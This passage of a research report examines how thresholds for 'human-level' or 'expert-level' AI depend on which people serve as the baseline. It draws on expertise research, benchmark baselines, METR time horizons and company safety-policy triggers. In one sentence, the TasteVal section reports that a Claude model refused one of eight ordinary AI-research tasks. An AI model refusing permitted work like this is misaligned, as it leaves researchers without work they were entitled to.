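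| Krakauer | 19 | Five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science | 90 per cent |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six areas of creativity | 81.5 per cent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | Ten widely used benchmarks | 75 per cent |
| Ilić and Gignac, as cited by Krakauer | 591 | A larger sample of language models | 66 per cent |

For comparison, the average in Warne and Burningham's human samples was 45.9 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

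The factor in *AGC-Bench* (2026) still appeared when the researchers dropped one of the six areas or analysed random groups of 60 models. It also remained when they removed the part of each score that they could predict from a test of reasoning with strings of letters. They take this to mean that creativity isn't just reasoning. But one kind of puzzle is a narrow measure of reasoning, and newer models may be better at both creative and uncreative work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) offers a different explanation for its own strong factor, which is that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

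Factor analysis describes how AI models differ from one another, not whether any one model is equally good at everything. It therefore doesn't show that AI models have more even abilities than people. Here are three invented models, with the percentage of tasks each one completes.

| | Coding | Planning a week's work |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 5 |
| Newer model | 60 | 10 |
| Newest model | 80 | 15 |

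The two columns are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet the newest model completes most of the coding tasks and hardly any of the planning ones. A weakness that every model shares doesn't affect the factor. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, and a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything.

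People's abilities are uneven too. Almost everyone is much better at recognising faces than at multiplying eight-digit numbers in their head, but g, the general factor of intelligence, doesn't reflect this because it measures only differences between people. Test makers also set the average person's score to the same value on every test, which makes the average human profile flat by definition.

A fair comparison of unevenness requires measuring people and AI systems on the same scale, such as the z-scores that Morris and colleagues used for two Google models. If people's results on the two tests correlated at 0.5, an average person's jaggedness index would be about 0.40, compared with 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About one person in 15 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 380 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are rough because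 the reference groups are mixed, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness on these two tests would be unusual for a person, though well within the human range.

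## How uneven experts' abilities are

Most of the people in these studies were ordinary adults taking tests of many different abilities. An "expert-level" threshold for one field doesn't depend on how well experts do outside that field, but it is a single level only if the experts perform about equally well and those who are good at one part of the field are good at the rest.

### What experts know

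Much of what psychologists know about expertise comes from chess. In the standard experiment, a player looks at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then tries to rebuild it from memory. Experts typically get about 80 per cent of the pieces right (Norman, 2005, *Research in clinical reasoning*). In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that experts have no more short-term memory than anyone else, but see familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, where a beginner sees separate pieces. Their evidence was that experts lost their large advantage when the pieces were rearranged at random (*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*). Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many, according to Kahneman and Klein (2009, *Conditions for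 Intuitive Expertise*).

Later studies found that experts keep some advantage even on random material. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) collected 55 experiments on chess players, musicians, programmers and others, and the experts did better in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or about 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. Sala and Gobet attribute the advantage to a few familiar chunks that turn up by chance even on a shuffled board. Experts might also have slightly better memories to begin with, which a test using only chess positions can't rule out. Either way, most of the advantage depends on knowing the material.

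This knowledge can be patchy even within chess. Most players specialise in a few openings, the early sequences of moves that they study in advance. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes experiments by Bilalić and colleagues in which players did about one standard deviation better on positions from their own openings than on positions from other openings. A grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play only like a master, the rank below. A chess rating therefore averages a player's performance over the positions they usually face, over which they have a good deal of control.

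Skill in other fields is harder to reduce to one rating. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) point out in *Domain General Models of Expertise* that some musicians are strong at sight-reading but weak at improvising, and that one mechanic may specialise in diesel engines and another in transmissions.

### One case predicts the next poorly

Medicine has the best evidence on how uneven expertise is. In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students question people trained to act as patients. Both groups used much the same method. They thought of several possible diagnoses within minutes, then looked for information to confirm or exclude them. The researchers had expected experts to have a general skill of clinical reasoning that students lacked, but found instead that the experts thought of better diagnoses. Success on one problem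 was also a poor predictor of success on another, with typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein, one of the Michigan researchers, called this "content specificity", and it is also known as *case specificity*.

Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, report that researchers have since found the same pattern with practically every method of assessment, even among cases from a single medical field. The correlations between cases are lower than those between many mental tests of quite different skills. But the comparison is a little unfair, because one case is a very short test, so luck strongly affects the result.

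Averaging over more cases reduces the luck. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation to expect between two tests of the same kind and length. If results on any two cases correlate at r, the average over n cases has a reliability of

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

According to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, examiners widely regard a reliability of 0.8 as sufficient. Reaching it takes 10 cases if the average correlation between scores on different cases (r) is 0.3, 16 if r is 0.2 and 36 if r is 0.1. An exam for surgical trainees needed 38 short exercises, or *stations*, to pass 0.8, which is consistent with these figures. Many real exams are less reliable. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined results from 39 studies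 of station-based exams and found an average reliability of 0.66.

The format of an exam matters less than one might expect. In a conference talk, van der Vleuten (2018), in *The assessment of Profesional Competence*, compared published estimates for different lengths of test:

| Hours of testing | Multiple choice | Oral exam | Clinical stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
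| 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Four hours of oral examination, which depends on the examiners' opinions, are more reliable than two hours of multiple choice.

Some later results complicate case specificity. Norman, Bordage and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the error in one exam came from differences between questions about the same case, and relatively little from differences between cases. For example, a doctor may recognise a disease but choose the wrong treatment. Some of what looks like uneven knowledge of diseases may therefore be uneven skill at the different steps of handling a single disease. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, concluded that performance also depends on a general problem-solving ability. Much of the research tested students and trainees, so specialists working in their own field may be more consistent.

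### Differences between experts

People with the same job can differ greatly in how much they produce. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimated the standard deviation (SD) of workers' output as a percentage of the average. Excluding sales jobs, it was about 19 per cent in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in the most complex. Someone 1 SD above average therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as someone 1 SD below in a simple job, and about 2.8 times as much in a highly complex one. This makes a threshold that refers to "a worker" less definite for complex jobs than for simple ones.

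Individual experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to, because the clinicians sometimes gave different answers when they had the same information and the formulas never did. This inconsistency also makes experts disagree with one another.

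In some fields, experts agree closely. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters mostly agreed about temperature and rain, and that their forecasts were highly accurate. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. For such tasks, someone drafting a "human-level" threshold could choose almost any competent forecaster as the standard.

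### When credentials don't predict accuracy

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied experts in different fields. As Kahneman and Klein recount, Shanteau found genuine expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

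Kahneman and Klein think that experts develop reliable intuition only when the situation contains clues to what will happen and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those clues. A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, but public information is little help in predicting a share price. Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor believed he could predict which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

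Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of strong and weak skills within a profession "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A job title therefore doesn't show which parts of the job someone does well.

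The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested 82,361 forecasts by 284 political and economic experts, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely did better than giving each of three possible outcomes the same probability, though they easily beat a group of undergraduates. Collins adds that neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own specialty made a difference. According to Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists read emerging situations better than attentive readers of The New York Times.

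Econlib (2005) objects that Tetlock's sample of questions "suffers from severe selection". Questions chosen to be difficult would exclude many that experts could answer easily and other people could not. Tetlock's results are therefore better evidence about hard political forecasts than about political scientists' knowledge in general.

A more recent comparison also found little overall benefit from specialist knowledge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, to predict risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting skill may be uneven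 too, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that it doesn't necessarily carry over between subjects.

In fields like these, "expert-level" can be a very low standard. An AI system that matched Tetlock's experts would be only slightly better than one that gave every outcome equal odds.

### Five readings of "expert-level"

"Expert-level" can refer to at least five standards:

- a *licensed practitioner*, who has met the minimum for entering the profession;
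- the *median specialist*, who does better than half of the people in the specialty;
- the *top specialist*, the best individual available;
- a *panel consensus*, the answer that several specialists reach together;
- a *team with complementary skills*, in which each member handles the work they do best.

Suppose a hospital gives three cardiologists and an AI system the same heart cases, with equal numbers of rhythm disorders, valve problems and diseases of the heart muscle. These invented scores are the percentages of correct diagnoses.

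| | Rhythm | Valves | Muscle | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Silva | 90 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Dr Okafor | 65 | 85 | 60 | 70 |
| Dr Lund | 75 | 75 | 90 | 80 |
| AI system | 86 | 88 | 60 | 78 |

Suppose the licensing exam uses similar cases and has a pass mark of 60. The three cardiologists have a median score of 75 and a top score of 80. If Silva takes the rhythm cases, Okafor the valve cases and Lund the muscle diseases, the team averages about 88.

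The panel decides by majority vote, so it is right whenever at least two of its members are. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of this on a valve case is

(0.70 × 0.85 × 0.75) + (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.15 × 0.75) + (0.30 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.865

The same calculation gives about 87 per cent for rhythm disorders and 81 per cent for muscle diseases, an average of 85. The panel would do worse if the doctors tended to miss the same cases.

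| Reading | Score to match on all cases | Does the system (78) reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed practitioner | 60 | Yes |
| Median specialist | 75 | Yes |
| Top specialist | 80 | No |
| Panel consensus | 85 | No |
| Team with complementary skills | 88 | No |

The developer and a critic could truthfully disagree about whether this system is expert-level, depending on whether they compare it with the median specialist or the whole team. A hospital that needed cover for an absent cardiologist might reasonably use the median specialist, but if it wanted to replace the whole department, the team would be the right comparison. The team is a composite human, since no single cardiologist scores 88.

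Narrowing the task changes the result. On valve cases alone, the system scores 88, higher than every doctor, the panel and the team, so it passes on all five readings. On muscle diseases, it barely meets the licensing standard and fails on the other four readings.

A panel can also supply the answer key, which is common when nobody can establish the truth independently. The panel then scores 100 by definition, so no system can beat it. A system that is right where the panel is wrong loses marks.

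*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that forecasting studies use different criteria for "superforecaster-level", and that recent studies use the pooled predictions of several expert forecasters as the standard. Pooling usually improves accuracy, so an AI could match a typical superforecaster and still fall short of that standard.

### Why narrow expert standards can still work

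Expertise is real, even though case specificity makes short tests of it unreliable. In *Problem solving in the clinical interview*, endocrinologists, junior doctors and medical students interviewed a patient with a hormone problem. The endocrinologists found the relevant facts with significantly fewer wasted questions and used them to reach the right diagnosis. Norman describes similar results for kidney specialists, who did much better than novices on very difficult kidney cases. Kahneman and Klein cite intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it.

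Tests can detect differences in expertise if the groups are large enough. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* evaluated a test of skill at heart ultrasound. With 15 people at each level of expertise, the scores distinguished the levels. A pilot with only nine physicians showed no significant link between expertise and scores, possibly because the group was too small.

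A good test need not be long either. *Script Concordance Tests* describes exams in which test-takers judge how a new piece of information should change a doctor's opinion. An exam with 20 cases and 60 questions takes an hour and has a reliability above 0.75. For a rule about one well-defined task, such as diagnosing valve problems, it would be practical to test a group of specialists this thoroughly and give an AI system the same cases.

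The number of cases the test needs depends on which reading the rule adopts. Suppose a student gets 50 per cent of cases right and a specialist gets 80 per cent. With about 18 independent cases each, the gap between them would be twice its standard error (the typical chance error). Separating a median specialist at 75 per cent from a top one at 80 per cent by the same margin would take about 560 cases each. Testers therefore need fairly few cases to show that a system performs more like a specialist than a student, but far more to show that it matches the best specialists.

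## What human baselines in AI benchmarks measure

Testing a well-chosen group of specialists on hundreds of cases is expensive, and the makers of AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) usually don't do it. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines. The checklist includes how many people took the test, how the researchers recruited them, whether people and models answered the same items, and how uncertain the results are. Wei and colleagues concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between models and people.

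*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has three human groups of 12 people each: high-school students, PhD students, and engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. If scores within a group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average would extend about 6 points either way. A model that scored 5 points above the 12 engineers' average might then be no better than engineers in general. Twelve people are also far too few to estimate a high percentile.

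Recruitment varies just as much. In the baseline group for *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments, 74.4 per cent of people had doctorates, and each person received questions that matched their field. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 420 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. They came from a pool with experience of evaluating AI models. The study excluded anyone in Italy or Germany, where some of the task links didn't work.

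The rules for taking the test also differ. *AwarenessBench* banned search engines and chatbots. Participants in the study of 420 people could search the internet and use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Comparing a model with these participants partly means comparing it with other models, and the human baseline will rise as those tools improve. *SciPredict* handled this better by giving people a second attempt with the same background information the models received.

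Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. If the human figure isn't an average, or the same kind of figure as the model's, the developer should say why. These details show readers what "human" means in each case, though they don't make baselines comparable.

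### How the choice of people moves the bar

MMLU, for years the best-known test of language models' knowledge, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, reported that ordinary online workers got 34.5 per cent right. They estimated expert performance at 89.8 per cent without giving the test to a group of experts. For subjects with real exams, they used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile, and for the others they made an educated guess.

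OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first model to beat the online workers on MMLU, scoring 43.9 per cent in 2020. More than three years later, in December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first to outperform human experts, with 90.0 per cent. Google's claim rested on a lead of 0.2 points over an expert score that was partly guesswork.

The human baseline for GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes from people who took the test. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *GPQA* that specialists with PhDs or in PhD programmes got 65 per cent right in their own field. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they spent over half an hour on each question and could search the web. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. Both groups were experts in some field, so the gap comes from the narrowness of expertise, which also makes doctors'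 performance vary from case to case.

Even the specialists' score depends on how researchers arrive at it. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, consists largely of questions that the specialists who checked them got right and most outsiders got wrong. Those specialists scored about 81 per cent on it, partly because their answers had helped decide which questions to include. OpenAI later recruited a new group of experts with PhDs, who scored 69.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored about 78 per cent in 2024, above the new experts but below the original ones.

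The gap between the average person and people collectively is even wider on ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used in their jaggedness example. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people in *H-ARC*. On the harder of two public sets of 400 puzzles, the average person solved 64.2 per cent. However, 790 of the 800 puzzles in the two sets were each solved by at least one person, so people collectively solved at least 97.5 per cent of the harder set.

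| Benchmark | Lower human figure | Higher human figure | A model in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 (online workers) | 89.8 (estimate for experts) | GPT-4, 86.4 (2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7 (newly recruited experts) | About 81 (experts who checked the questions) | o1, about 78 (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2 (average person) | At least 97.5 (solved by anyone) | Gemini 3 Pro, 75 (2025) |

Successors to all three models have passed the higher human baselines on MMLU and GPQA. The ARC comparison is also inexact, because the organisers score models on a partly private set of puzzles, while the people in this comparison solved public ones. But each of the three models was above or below human level depending on which human baseline was used, and a more accurate test of the model would not have changed that.

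When a human baseline pools people's answers and counts a puzzle as solved if anyone solves it, the score depends on how many people contribute. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of three people solves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With ten people it is about 89 per cent. The group also gets credit for a correct answer even if its members couldn't have agreed on which answer was correct. Pooled scores help puzzle designers show that a puzzle is solvable, but they are a poor measure of what a person or even a committee can do.

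Researchers can also raise the bar by leaving out people who fail. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software that helps models reason visually, describes the baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the newer interactive version. The organisers recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game without instructions. The human standard for a level is the median number of actions taken by only those who completed it, or the larger of the two middle values when an even number of people finish.

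If four of ten players finish a level, in 30, 40, 50 and 90 actions, the standard is 50. A system that finishes in 50 actions only matches the human baseline, even though it did better than seven of the ten players. This is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, since someone who never finishes has no final count, but it doesn't measure how a typical member of the public performs. *VISTA* also defines "human" performance in two other ways. For another set of games, it uses the median score of everyone who played, and for a set of visual puzzles, it uses the accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

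### The best expert on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a more current comparison with experts. It uses eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, to measure how well models design AI research experiments and learn from the results. The person or model taking the test describes an experiment, and a separate AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill from affecting the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

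Jaffe and Sherburn score models by *compute multiplier*. If the experts' best attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but restricting the comparison to the other seven gives 2.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The overall standard is therefore another composite, because the person who did best at choosing data may not have been the one who did best at fine-tuning a model.

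There were 24 experts for eight tasks, or about three per task. A fourth expert from the same pool would have a one in four chance of beating the other three on a task, since each of the four is equally likely to come first. If skill on one task were unrelated to skill on another, the chance of beating the three experts on all eight tasks would be (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. Skills are surely related to some extent, so the true chance is higher, but few researchers would match the top expert in each of the eight tasks.

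A model can exceed the expert baseline overall without matching it on every task. Its overall efficiency multiplier is a geometric mean, so a large lead on some tasks can offset a deficit on others. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so "2.3 times as efficient as the best experts" is an average of very uneven results.

The comparison favored humans in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six attempts by each model on each task but used only the best human attempt. The models were also much cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly because of salaries, so the money spent on one expert attempt would have paid for about 32 by the model.

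In other respects the test was easier on the models. Its tasks gave fast, clear feedback, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible and would probably also have done worse without them, so 0.54 likely understates how the model would compare with people if the scoring were hidden from both.

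Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted the final submissions by originality and found that none, from either the models or the experts, included a genuinely new component. Without the experts' results, a reader might have concluded that the models were less original than human researchers. The experts did have better habits in some ways. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

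*TasteVal* can rank people and models by results because each task has a measurable outcome. Without such an outcome, a benchmark has to use people's opinions as the answer key. Anthropic's TASTE, a test of research judgment, uses 92 pairs of research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. A model that scored 80 per cent would be slightly better than a researcher at predicting what other researchers prefer, which may not be the same as having better judgment. The 77 per cent figure is also specific to these pairs, because Anthropic looked for cases on which people agreed.

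### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's *time horizon* is the most influential attempt to put AI on a human scale. Instead of asking what share of people a model beats, METR asks how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do a set of software tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
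2. An AI model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's overall ability and β sets how steeply success falls as that time increases. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α is 5, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same model would succeed on 27 per cent of tasks that take people 64 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 12 minutes.

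Human time is a useful guide to how difficult a task is for AI, but a model can still consistently fail at some tasks that people finish quickly. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours or that it can do half of every two-hour job.

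Difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

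### Who the timed people were

The people METR timed were skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. At this kind of work, they are well above the average adult and also above the average programmer.

The people who set METR's baselines were new to the work, and someone new to a program takes longer than its maintainer because they have to learn where everything is. When METR gave contractors a small set of issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for long tasks, a 40-hour time horizon would be only 2 to 8 hours when measured by how long the tasks take someone who knows the code.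 That ratio comes from very few issues, and it would probably be smaller for work that needs little background.

Other choices move the scale less. METR let people use AI on some of its machine-learning tasks. *weirdml time horizons* points out that people finish faster with AI help, which shortens the human times for the tasks and therefore the models' horizons. That essay's own baseline is a median AI researcher working without AI, but it uses language models to estimate how long such a researcher would take. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and warns that the horizons depend on the human baseline and the kind of task, so they aren't fixed properties of a model.

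Many of METR's human times are estimates too. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically had about four human attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of tasks without enough valid times. Human times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for the best models. When METR (2026) expanded its test in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more.

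In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for METR's time horizons by 14 per cent. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone indicate. An error as large as the typical difference between one timed person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

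The *doubling time*, the time the best models take to double their horizon, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, every task would count as twice as long and every model's horizon would double, but the rate of growth would be the same. If METR used better people for harder tasks, however, the long tasks would look too short, and real growth would be faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

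Changing the tasks has more effect on the trend. When METR added tasks, removed some and corrected others, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### The latest horizons

In early 2026 the leading models began to exceed the range that the test could measure reliably. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

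METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that needs judgment and has no answer to check.

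Critics doubt that these hours carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks done inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The gap may come from METR's tasks rather than the people it timed, since the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones. But someone who reads "a week of human work" as a week of a colleague's normal work could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

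### Turning disagreement into months

Factors like these sound fatal to any human-level threshold, but their importance depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two people agree that a rule should take effect when a model's horizon matches a human standard, and one of them sets the standard k times as high as the other. If the horizon doubles every d months, models will pass the lower standard first and the higher one

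d × log₂(k) months

later. This is because a k-fold increase takes log₂(k) doublings, each lasting d months. With k = 4 and d = 4, there are two doublings, so the two sides disagree about eight months. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the disagreements described above work out as follows.

| Source of disagreement | k | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to count failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
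| Typical difference between timed people | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Contractors or people who know the code | 5 to 18 | 8.4 to 15 |
| METR's tasks or work inside AI companies (Naam) | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 |

Most disputes about which people to use as the baseline amount to a difference of between a few months and a little over a year of AI progress. Uncertainty about a single model can be just as large. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom, equivalent to 13 months of progress. Testing on more long tasks would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't settle whether models should be compared with contractors or maintainers.

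The formula assumes that both measures grow at the same steady rate. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than METR's. If so, the gap in the last row will widen and 19 months is too short. The choice of measure can also change the doubling time, d. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people fail at long tasks too, and instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. On that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's usual measure over the same period. A fourfold disagreement about the standard would therefore last under four months at the first rate and almost 14 at the second.

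*TasteVal* has the same feature. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, while a measure of the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. If replacing the best expert with a typical one halved the standard, AI would reach "expert level" about 3 months earlier on the first measure and more than a year earlier on the second. Percentage scores can't keep doubling, so for tests that use them, the equivalent shift in months is the gap between the two standards divided by the number of points models gain each month.

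The best horizon also rises in steps as new models come out. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, raised it from about 5 hours to about 12. If one official had set a threshold at 6 hours and another at 11, that release would have crossed both.

An imprecise "human-level" threshold is tolerable when the duty it triggers costs little to begin early. A rule that requires extra testing could use the lowest reasonable standard, and at worst a company would run several months of unnecessary tests. Imprecision is much less tolerable when the duty is as expensive as halting a release, because the company then has a strong reason to prefer the highest standard and can defend that choice in good faith.

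But the imprecision is no less dangerous when fast progress shortens the dispute. The best horizon grows fourfold during the eight months in the example, and it would also grow fourfold if d were one month and the dispute lasted two. If a system becomes dangerous between the two standards, a rule based on the higher one takes effect too late, however short the delay.

Under a rule based on the lower standard, the same gap would give a company time to prepare. If the danger begins at the higher standard, with k = 4 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the company would have about seven months to put its safeguards in place. With the 14-month doubling time of *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier before December 2025, the company would have had 28 months. If the safeguards take a year to build, seven months isn't enough, and the threshold has to be set below even the lower standard.

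## What the triggers in company policies and laws compare

Few of the triggers in company policies and laws refer to human-level AI in general. Most mention people only in a specific role, such as the users an AI system helps or the staff it replaces. Whether uneven human abilities make a trigger undecidable depends largely on that role.

The main examples come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, California's law SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, a US Senate bill, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

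| Part that people play | Triggers |
|---|---|
| They receive the AI's help | Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons |
| The AI replaces a scarce expert | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons; "expert-level assistance" in SB 53 is similar |
| The AI replaces or adds to a workforce | Anthropic's research staff, Google DeepMind's research teams, OpenAI's research assistant |
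| Their progress without AI is the baseline for speed | Second conditions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds; Google DeepMind's acceleration level |
| The AI matches people in general | The Senate bill's "superintelligence"; the contract's "AGI" |
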